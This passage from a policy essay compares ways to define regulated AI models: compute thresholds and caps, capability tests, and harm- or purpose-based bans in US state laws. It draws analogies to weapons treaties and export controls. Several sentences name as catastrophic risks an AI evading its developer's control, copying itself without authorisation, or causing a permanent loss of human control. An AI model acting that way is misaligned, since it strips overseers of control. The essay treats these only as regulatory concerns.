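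These arguments date from 2024, although Pistillo and colleagues' journal article appeared in 2025, and one part has become less convincing. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long initial training run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, as for its pre-training. If so, counting only pre-training would miss about half of the compute used in those two stages. The EU counts both, which now looks like the better choice.

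Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each answer, which no training threshold counts. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Pistillo, who has defended compute thresholds, has since written with Villalobos about four techniques for building a highly capable model while staying under one. Ord still would not necessarily abandon compute thresholds, because the most capable models will probably go on using a great deal of training compute. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) reaches a similar view from test data in which models with more training scored higher, whatever the amount of computation per answer.

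### Compute caps as bans

Some proposed international treaties would go much further and prohibit training above a certain amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four set such a cap, and the other four focus on verification without specifying a figure.

The lowest cap, 10^24 FLOP, comes from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it safely. As Ruiloba Portilla describes the plan, developers would need approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP, and a separate ban would stop them from using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Koopmanschap and Barten list a cap of 10^25 FLOP for *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which gives that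 figure as an example of an initial ceiling. Two proposals from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, set the cap at 10^27 FLOP and require a licence from 10^25.

| Cap | Proposal | 70 billion parameters (6.3×10^24) | 400 billion parameters (3.6×10^25) | System B (5×10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's team | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
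| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Allowed | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |

MIRI's cap would also prohibit training System A, the predatory sales chatbot, but only because the training would use 3×10^24 FLOP. The cap would equally prohibit a harmless model trained with the same amount of compute.

Miotti and Aguirre would also limit the speed of computing clusters. A cluster running continuously would take more than three years to perform 10^27 operations at Miotti's limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, and nearly four months at Aguirre's limit of 10^20. Presumably the delay would give inspectors time to notice a violation.

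Al Ramiah and colleagues argue for a limit that applies before anyone is hurt. Aviation engineers can estimate the risk of a crash because they have a long record of crashes and understand how aircraft fail. Nobody has such a record for advanced AI, and some of its failures may be impossible to predict. The researchers think testing a model for dangerous abilities doesn't solve this problem, because testers look for the dangers they have thought of. A cap on computing power doesn't require anyone to predict what will go wrong. It also applies before the model exists, so it doesn't depend on a government regaining control of a system.

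They would still use tests to adjust the cap. When a new model matches the best earlier performance with less compute, a panel of experts could lower the cap accordingly. The tests would measure broad ability, so the panel would not have to identify when a model becomes dangerous.

This reverses Heim and Koessler's rule of proportion, since it bases the most drastic measure available on a proxy they consider very crude. They make an exception for high thresholds that affect only a few rich companies. A cap of 10^27 might qualify, but a cap of 10^24 would not, because many companies and some universities could afford a run of that size. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, it costs about $700,000 in hardware.

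The caps also differ by a factor of a thousand. They all rest on the principle that the line must come before the harm, but that principle doesn't determine where to draw it, and the spread suggests that nobody knows how much compute is dangerous.

### From a test score to a legal category

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares ways to define the most advanced AI models, usually called frontier models. It describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A law that refers to capability directly relies on one fewer proxy, and it keeps working if developers learn to train powerful models with less compute. But capability is far harder to measure. And because the tests come after training, a capability threshold can control a model's release much more easily than its development. Turning a score into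 a legal category also requires settling which tasks count, how hard the testers should try, where the cut-off lies and who decides.

Researchers have not agreed on which tasks to test. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, imagines a rule requiring security measures for any AI agent that scores highly on CyBench, a set of hacking exercises. A law could adopt that rule now, but there may be no test of biological risk that experts trust as much. The European Commission relied largely on compute even to define general-purpose models, a category about breadth of ability. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, it preferred a single compute threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to a list of tasks or capabilities. It also requires that the model can generate language, images or video, and it excludes specialised models such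 as weather forecasters.

Testers have to draw out a model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later improvements to a trained model can raise its performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, so they want testers to fine-tune the model and add such improvements before judging it. The definition in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 similarly covered models that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks, even if the developer had added safeguards.

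A model's test score also depends on how long it can work on each problem. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached 70 percent on a hard science test using some 111,000 tokens of reasoning. Models trained with a tenth as much computation needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score. A tester who stopped them at 111,000 tokens would have put them below a 70 percent cut-off, while one who allowed 1.6 million would have counted them as meeting it. Ord therefore suggests that regulators who rely on capability tests should assume that users will run models with a lot of computation.

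California's S.B. 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows how awkward the cut-off can be. The version that the state Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. To include powerful models that needed less compute, it also covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much compute "in 2024". But Heim and Koessler found that, as of July 2024, nobody had officially reported a model above 10^26 FLOP, so there may have been no such model to compare against.

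A fixed cut-off based on one year's models covers more developers as their models improve. The EU's wording avoids this by covering models that match or exceed "the most advanced" ones. Taken literally, though, that wording would stop covering a model as soon as competitors overtook it, even if it was as dangerous as before.

The state Assembly dropped the capability clause after complaints that the bill would stifle innovation. The Senate's version had covered any model that met either the compute threshold or the capability clause, so it included capable models that were cheap to train. The final text covered a model only if it passed 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, which excluded cheaper models however capable they were. The Institute's lawyers thought the cost condition would make no difference at first, because a 10^26 run already cost more than $100 million. Heim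 and Koessler's estimate was $70 million, assuming a low rental price for chips. At that price, the condition would have excluded some models immediately.

Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency decide whether a model is covered. More commonly, a legislature writes a broad definition and an agency fills in the details, because the agency has more expertise and can revise its rules faster. This approach became riskier in the United States in 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges need no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

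The Institute illustrates the change with a case about electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department defined them as motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court upheld the definition because it found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today a court would decide for itself which reading was more faithful to the law.

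An AI agency that redefined "frontier model" without express permission from Congress would face the same risk. Even permission to adjust the compute threshold might not be enough. If a new kind of AI proved powerful but needed little compute to train, and the agency switched from compute to capability tests, developers could argue that Congress had never authorised so large a change.

A law could also define frontier models by how little regulators know about them. American law restricts the manufacture of any chemical that is missing from a government list of known substances. A comparable AI law would cover unfamiliar models and exempt them once regulators understood what they could do. This definition fits the worry about unknown dangers better than any score does, but the Institute's lawyers expect it would still need a proxy for unfamiliarity, or an official with the power to decide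 which models qualify.

### The appeals of 2025

The Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is strong public support for building such AI and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably.

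The Statement defines prohibited AI by capability, but it sets no test or cut-off and names no one to apply them. A treaty could not use this definition as it stands, though a short statement may not be able to offer more. Testers need a finished model, so a developer could break a ban on development before anyone could prove it. MIRI's team has the same aim and turned it into three compute figures, which an inspector could at least apply during training. The Statement adds a condition for lifting the ban, which depends on knowledge, like the rule for unfamiliar chemicals.

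The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. It leaves the choice of red lines to governments, but the organisers' examples mix several kinds of definition. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance depends on purpose, while a ban on systems able to copy or improve themselves without human authorisation depends on capability. None of the examples depends on compute. Negotiators would have to define each red line they adopted separately, and the surveillance ban would probably need no technical threshold.

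### When an ability is not yet a harm

Critics of either a compute or a capability threshold can argue that being able to cause harm is different from causing it, and that a ban would take System B away from its users because of something it might do.

Supporters reply that some harms cannot be undone. Al Ramiah and colleagues have in mind biological weapons and a permanent loss of human control over AI. A court can order the makers of System A to repay their customers, but no court order could undo the harm of a pandemic. If people permanently lost control of AI, courts might be unable to enforce their orders.

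The reply is a good argument for acting early. It doesn't show that any particular model brings such a disaster closer, and someone who accepts it could still prefer a ban on models that are "reasonably likely" to cause one. The two sides mainly disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. It would be extremely difficult to show that a model is likely to cause a disaster that has never happened, and under a compute cap the authority doesn't have to prove anything about the individual model. The Statement on Superintelligence would also shift the burden, by making developers wait until scientists and the public are satisfied. Shifting the burden makes sense if the feared harm is both irreversible and reasonably plausible, but it means banning some models that would have been harmless. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, those would include models that Heim and Koessler already placed below the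 frontier in 2024.

AI researchers disagree about using compute thresholds even as triggers. Bommasani sorts the literature into three positions. Some researchers, including Heim and Koessler, think the thresholds are desirable if governments use them well. Sara Hooker argues in a 2024 paper that governments should avoid them because compute is a poor proxy for risk. Others, including Bommasani in earlier work, oppose using compute alone but might combine it with measures closer to the risk. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but neglects the thresholds' purpose as a first filter, which can be crude if a better test follows. Their view is therefore closer to the third position than Bommasani's grouping suggests.

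## The case for combining a named harm with a technical test

A compute threshold can serve as a first filter, but the law still has to state what it forbids. Supporters of a combined definition would base the prohibition on a named harm, or the intention to cause it, and use technical criteria to decide where an authority should look. Diplomats took this approach in a chemical weapons treaty in the early 1990s. Several American states have since tied a compute threshold to a named catastrophe, though the harm and the technical test have different roles in their laws than in the treaty.

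### Chemical weapons

Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but armies also used it as a weapon in the First World War. A treaty that banned it outright would stop waterworks from using it. If a treaty banned only a list of poisons, chemists could evade it by inventing a new one. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 avoids both problems by making the ban depend on purpose. Article II defines a toxic chemical as one that "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm" to people or animals. Every toxic chemical counts as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the convention. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

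The convention lists the permitted purposes instead of the forbidden ones: peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity; and law enforcement. Police may therefore use tear gas on rioters, but the same gas is a chemical weapon when an army uses it as a method of warfare.

A government could claim a peaceful purpose for almost anything, so the types and quantities it holds must also fit the purpose. Inspectors can measure a stockpile even though they can't read intentions. A laboratory that tests gas masks might plausibly need a few grams of nerve agent, but not several tonnes.

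An annex adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which guide declarations and inspections. Under guidelines reproduced by the OPCW (2019), states considering a chemical for Schedule 1 take into account whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, and whether it otherwise has a high potential for such use. Ricin is on that schedule. Chlorine is on none of the three, but it is still unlawful as a weapon. According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not it is listed.

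Mistakes in the schedules therefore do limited damage. If the negotiators left out a poison, inspectors may not look for it, but using it as a weapon is still illegal. States later had to add a family of nerve agents to Schedule 1, but those agents were already illegal as weapons. A company that makes a listed chemical for a permitted purpose may have to file declarations and accept inspections, but it can usually keep making the chemical.

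### Cluster munitions

The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) combines harm and technical criteria the other way round. A cluster munition scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Riordan's introductory note for the United Nations, *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, describes two humanitarian objections. The weapons readily strike soldiers and civilians alike, and many submunitions fail to explode at first and go on killing people for years.

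The states that began the negotiations in 2007 wanted to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Some participants disliked the phrase because it implied that other harm to civilians would be acceptable. The definition they adopted the following year is technical. It covers any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that weigh less than 20 kilograms each. Article 2 then exempts a munition that meets all of these conditions:

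- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each also has an electronic feature that makes it inoperable, for example when a battery runs out.

The article sets these conditions "to avoid indiscriminate area effects" and the risks from unexploded submunitions. A handful of submunitions that each look for a tank cannot cover a whole field, and the electronic features limit how many live submunitions remain in the ground.

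Governments that wanted to keep the weapons proposed a performance test instead, such as a failure rate below 1 percent. Their opponents replied that test results from perfect conditions rarely hold in combat, where submunitions catch in trees or land on soft soil. By Riordan's figures, up to 4 million submunitions fell on Lebanon during Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah, so even a true failure rate of 1 percent would have left up to 40,000 unexploded. The negotiators preferred features that an engineer can check by taking a munition apart. AI capability tests have a weakness similar to that of the failure-rate test, because their scores depend on how the testers run them.

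They accepted some arbitrary results in return. The convention permits a munition with nine submunitions and all the required features even if it kills civilians, but prohibits one with ten even if each hits its intended tank. A gap in the technical criteria for cluster munitions is also a gap in the ban, unlike a gap in the chemical schedules, which leaves the ban on chemical weapons intact. Stating the aim in the article may help a little, because a lawyer could argue that the exemption was never meant for a weapon that met the letter of the conditions but still scattered explosives over a village.

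### S.B. 1047 and the veto

California's S.B. 1047 applied a ban based on harm only to models that met compute and cost thresholds. Developers of those models had to guard against "critical harm". As Pillsbury summarises it, this meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight in a way that would be criminal for a person.

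California's *SB 1047* would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This prohibition was based on the model's likely effect, whereas an earlier draft had relied on capability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described that draft's test as whether a model had a "hazardous capability", meaning that people could use it to cause such harms in ways that would be significantly more difficult without it.

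Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a key question was whether to base the threshold for regulation on cost and computation or to evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He thought a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Instead, it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He agreed California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

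Some of this criticism was unfair. The bill's prohibition depended on the risk of critical harm, so a large model without that risk would not have breached it, although the developer would still have had to write and follow a safety plan. Newsom's point about small models was stronger. The prohibition applied only to models that had passed the compute and cost tests. Unlike the ban on chemical weapons, which covers unlisted poisons, the bill's ban would not have covered a small model that helped someone make a biological weapon, however unreasonable the risk.

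The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the alternative to regulating developers was to let companies develop unsafe systems and then restrict their use, "with no way to enforce that on users". This is a good reason to regulate developers, but it doesn't show that compute and cost are the right tests for deciding which ones to regulate.

### The laws California and New York passed

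Exactly a year after the veto, California enacted S.B. 53, with the same compute threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statute, which defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a disaster of a stated size in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

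New York's RAISE Act now uses almost the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed in March 2026 aligned the act with California's law.

| | S.B. 1047 | S.B. 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
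|---|---|---|---|
| Named harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same as S.B. 53 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Financial test | Training cost above $100 million | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the fullest duties | Same as S.B. 53 |
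| Main rule | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish and follow a safety plan | Publish and follow a safety plan; file a disclosure statement |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The new laws dropped the prohibition on unreasonable risk. S.B. 53 requires a large developer to explain in its safety plan how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it tests for them and what precautions it takes. The law thus uses compute to determine which models it covers, and the company tests those models for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe as the law defines it. A large developer that breaks its own plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million. But a developer that finds a catastrophic risk may still release the model if it reports the risk honestly and follows its plan, even if the plan is lax.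 *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

New York is somewhat stricter about procedure. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Repeat violations can cost $3 million each. A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is a ban too, but the developer can lift it by filing the statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs.

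Neither state has solved the problem of small models. New York's original act also covered distilled models, but the 2026 amendments removed them. California's legislature conceded in S.B. 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law. California's whistleblower protection goes a little further, because employees responsible for safety may report a catastrophic danger from any of their company's general-purpose models, including those below the 10^26 threshold. But the company must still have trained, or begun to train, a model above that threshold.

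The laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### Texas bans by intent

Texas chose a purpose-based ban with no compute threshold. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, signed in June 2025 and effective from 1 January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. It also bans AI built with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the "sole intent" of infringing constitutional rights or producing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes.

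The word "sole" could exempt an app that undresses people in photographs if its makers also intended it to remove backgrounds. Protocol IV avoids a similar problem by covering blinding lasers that also have other functions. The clause on discrimination is also narrow, because unequal results alone do not prove intent. The Dutch benefits algorithm would probably have been allowed under that clause unless somebody had meant it to discriminate.

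The Texas ban applies to small systems, and the law protects the developer of a general-purpose model from liability when somebody else misuses it. The state's attorney general can demand information about a system's purpose, training data and outputs after receiving a complaint. The company then has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general may sue. But the law has no technical filter, like the chemical schedules, that the attorney general could use to decide which companies to examine before anyone complains. California's law has a technical filter but doesn't ban the harm it names.

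An earlier Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required businesses to assess AI systems whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to jobs, loans, health care or other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this could have applied to an employer who merely advertised a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The bill failed, but it shows how far a rule can extend when it covers any material effect and has no technical limit.

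### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the test to the company instead of the model, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Their sample text uses an illustrative threshold of $1 billion and covers any developer that spent more than that on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

They argue, as Ord does, that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. Shortly before S.B. 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Counting compute may also become harder. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design and its developer uses that design to train a smaller model, lawmakers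 would have to decide whether the smaller model counts.

Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a powerful algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a laboratory's safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American regulators supervise largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. By contrast, regulators approve drugs one by one, because a maker's later actions usually don't make a medicine it has already shipped more dangerous.

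They also argue that a capability threshold covering only models with known dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties. A spending threshold would remove that incentive because it would cover a company whatever its tests found.

A company could try to avoid regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers. They give more weight to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller firms. In that case they would still regulate the largest developers, but they admit that "we do not have any very good answer" for the rest.

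Spending is another proxy, and the sample text still has to define which research counts. It defines this partly by purpose and partly by capability, covering work aimed at models with reasoning comparable to a typical human's. S.B. 53 already partly follows this approach by adding a revenue test for the developer. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law's requirements apply to about five to eight companies. A company with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would avoid S.B. 53's fullest duties, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it if it spent enough on research.

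### Whether the faults add up

A definition that combines a named harm with a technical test could have the faults of both. Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the compute threshold in the state laws is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Adding a named catastrophe brings back the problem of showing that an unprecedented disaster is likely.

The usual reply is that the two parts serve different purposes. That reply holds for the chemical treaty because the ban applies whether or not a chemical is on a schedule. It is weaker for S.B. 1047, because the ban didn't cover models that the bill's filter missed.

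An AI law based on the chemical treaty would ban the release of any model, regardless of size, that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It would use compute or spending only to decide who must test and report. The developer of System B would have to test it but could release it if the risk was acceptable. The developer of a small model that helped amateurs produce a pathogen might not have to file reports, but would still break the law by releasing it.

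The technical test also has to identify the systems likely to cause the harm. Chemicals qualify for Schedule 1 because of their history or potential as weapons. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, no research suggested that models above 10^26 operations were especially likely to pose a catastrophic risk. The EU's compute threshold similarly does little to identify chatbots like System A. Maldonado would replace the fixed figure with a regularly updated definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophe, and leave harms such as discrimination to separate laws on how people use AI.

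A ban that applied to every developer would also remove the certainty that the compute threshold gives small developers. A university could no longer rely on its model's small size to know that it was legal, and would have to judge the risk itself. The chemical treaty reduces this uncertainty by listing permitted purposes, so a waterworks knows that it may keep chlorine. Such a list would help much less with a general-purpose model, because its developer cannot predict all its uses.

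## Which definitions survive technical change

Engineers will keep changing the technology whichever definition a legislature chooses. Some weapons treaties and export rules are old enough to show how such changes affect definitions. Their numerical thresholds went out of date, sometimes within months. Definitions based on effect or purpose have lasted longer, although one lasted partly because it covered so little.

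### The fate of 400 grams

The states that restricted explosive projectiles in 1868 treated the limit on them as a technical matter. The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* begins by crediting a military commission with having "fixed the technical limits at which the necessities of war ought to yield" to humanity.

Trobec (2026), in *Old Laws, New Bullets*, calls the 400-gram limit an arbitrary line between rifle and artillery ammunition. An ordinary rifle bullet already disables the one soldier it hits, so the delegates thought an explosion inside the body would only add suffering. They did not ban artillery shells, which could disable several people at once. Some delegations were wary of regulating weapons at all while the technology was changing. Britain argued that it was unwise when nobody could foresee future developments, and Sweden's delegates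 said that "one cannot prejudge the progress of science".

They were right about the number. Armies later had to fight aircraft and light armoured vehicles, and a small projectile that pierces the skin and explodes inside destroys them effectively. Soldiers also began firing 40 mm grenades from launchers, which became common in the Vietnam War. All this ammunition appears to break the 1868 rule, yet Trobec finds that states hardly protested. According to a textbook that Trobec quotes, the clause has "no longer any practical importance", though nobody amended it.

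The surviving rule is narrower and doesn't mention weight. On the reading Trobec favours, customary law prohibits explosive bullets that can hurt only a single enemy, so a grenade that bursts among several soldiers is lawful. Trobec explains that an ordinary bullet already carries enough energy from its propellant to disable a person, so an explosive charge adds more energy for no further military gain. The delegates' own reasoning was very similar.

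A dispute over one bullet shows how the declaration works without its 400-gram limit. In December 1998 the ICRC told American officials that tests showed a 12.7 mm bullet from the Norwegian manufacturer Raufoss breached the declaration. The bullet pierces the skin of a helicopter or light vehicle and then bursts into about fifteen burning fragments. It weighs about 43 grams, so on a literal reading it was illegal, and establishing that required no firing tests. But the governments argued about what it did inside a body. When experts from the four countries that made the ammunition met in March 1999, they agreed that the 400-gram limit was obsolete. Parks, who led the American delegation, described the dispute in *Small Arms Review* in 2006.

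The experts also demanded new tests. The original testers had fired from 100 metres into blocks of soap, which is denser than flesh, but armies intended the bullet for targets 500 to 1,500 metres away. In September 1999, testers at Thun in Switzerland slowed the bullets to match a range of 500 metres. Parks reports that none of those bullets exploded, but he also says the official Swiss report suggested that the explosive might have burned late in six of eighteen shots, and early in two shots at full speed. Norwegian researchers rejected that interpretation in 2004. Parks is a partisan witness, and the experts represented governments with an interest in the bullet. ICRC lawyers maintain that the Swiss range also ran the first tests, under accepted protocols.

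Defining the prohibited bullets by effect instead of weight kept the rule in use but shifted the dispute to laboratory tests. The result depended on the range, the target material and how often a bullet had to explode before the rule applied. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)*, give the modern rule as "The anti-personnel use of bullets which explode within the human body is prohibited." The US government objected that states had accepted a ban only on bullets designed to explode in the body. The ICRC's lawyers had left out "designed" because it would have required proof of the designer's intent. They meant to cover any bullet that foreseeably explodes in a body in normal use.

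### Export limits on computers

The 400-gram limit held for decades, while the American limit on exporting fast computers sometimes lasted only months. The computer limit was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Export Administration (1994) raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. Five years later, the Bureau of Export Administration (1999) raised a limit for countries such as China and Russia from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS. That limit reached 28,000 in August 2000, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised it to 85,000.

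In January 2002 the president raised the limit again, to 190,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold increase, or a doubling about every ten months. The president had justified the last increase by predicting that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002. GAO asked the ten companies on the president's list and found that only one was making them. The State Department thought countries could get around the limit by linking cheaper computers together, but a Defense Department analysis had found that linked machines did not match a single fast one.

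GAO also considered MTOPS a flawed measure, and in 2006 the government replaced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced the weighted teraflop, a unit based on trillions of floating-point operations per second, and the new limit was 0.75. GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006) accepted that the agencies had collected plenty of data, but GAO couldn't establish why they had chosen that figure. Of the 29 computers the government had licensed for export with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 no longer needed a licence under the new limit.

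Limits set with the better formula also became outdated. The limit was 29 weighted teraflops by 2022 and rose to 70 in March 2023, more than ninety times the 2006 figure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that commercial servers were about to exceed 29, and that 70 would leave room for "a few years' growth". The bureau expected no change in the number of licence applications, because the limit was only keeping pace with the industry.

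A limit that rises as the industry advances doesn't measure danger, because a computer that could help design a missile in 2001 could still do so in 2023. GAO made much the same objection in 2006. Raising the limit makes sense if the aim is to keep rivals a few years behind, but not if it is to deny them a particular ability.

For AI chips, the government now combines several measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China, instead of a probable refusal, if a chip stays below 21,000 on a scale of processing performance and below 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. China may also receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers. Using two measurements makes it harder to design a chip around the rule, but both limits reflect chips already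 on sale in January 2026, such as Nvidia's H200, and will presumably become outdated too.

### Lasers after 1995

Protocol IV bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It sets no limit on power or wavelength, so it had no figure to update. Most of the laser weapons that armies have openly fielded since 1995 do something else. Dazzlers, for example, produce a glare that briefly stops people from seeing. American soldiers used green ones in Iraq to warn drivers approaching checkpoints. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding the crew of a Philippine vessel with a green laser, which China denied.

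High-energy lasers burn through drones, small boats or rockets. The US Navy installed one of about 30 kilowatts on the USS *Ponce* in 2014, and Israel's military received its first operational Iron Beam, which shoots down rockets and drones, at the end of 2025. A hand-held dazzler usually emits less than a watt. Negotiators in 1995 would have struggled to choose a power limit that made sense for both kinds of weapon. A test based on design applies to both without difficulty, and it leaves them outside the ban unless their makers built them to blind people permanently.

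No court or treaty body is known to have judged any of these weapons unlawful under the protocol. That is weak evidence of compliance, because the protocol sets up no inspections or court, and governments do their own legal reviews.

The ban has also lasted because it is narrow. A dazzler can burn the retina if a soldier uses it from too close, and stray light from a high-energy laser can injure people well away from the target. In both cases the protocol requires feasible precautions, but its ban does not apply. The ban also wouldn't cover an anti-drone laser that a commander turned on soldiers' eyes, because its makers had built it for drones. The ICRC proposed an effect-based sentence prohibiting blinding as a method of warfare, which would have covered that order, but states rejected it. That sentence would have needed no more updating than the wording states adopted, and it would have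 protected more people.

### Nerve agents outside the schedules

The general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention faced a more direct test. Soviet chemists had developed a family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, that the treaty's schedules did not list. In March 2018 attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after contact with the same kind of agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

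The attack was unlawful even though Schedule 1 of the treaty didn't yet list the Novichoks, because the attackers had used a toxic chemical to harm people. In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add them, the first additions in the treaty's history, and the change took effect in June 2020.

The longer list soon proved incomplete. In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The OPCW, which carries out the treaty's inspections, found that the agent resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the schedule. Using it as a weapon was still illegal, so states could keep correcting the list without rewriting the ban.

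### How fast a compute threshold decays

A threshold in FLOP ages because developers learn to get the same performance from less training. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. If that continues, the compute needed after t months is:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

C₀ is the compute needed at the start, and h is the halving time in months. A tenfold fall takes about 3.32 halvings, or roughly 27 months if h is eight. A capability that needs 10^25 FLOP now would then need 10^24 after a little over two years and 10^23 after about four and a half.

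*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites newer estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of that range.

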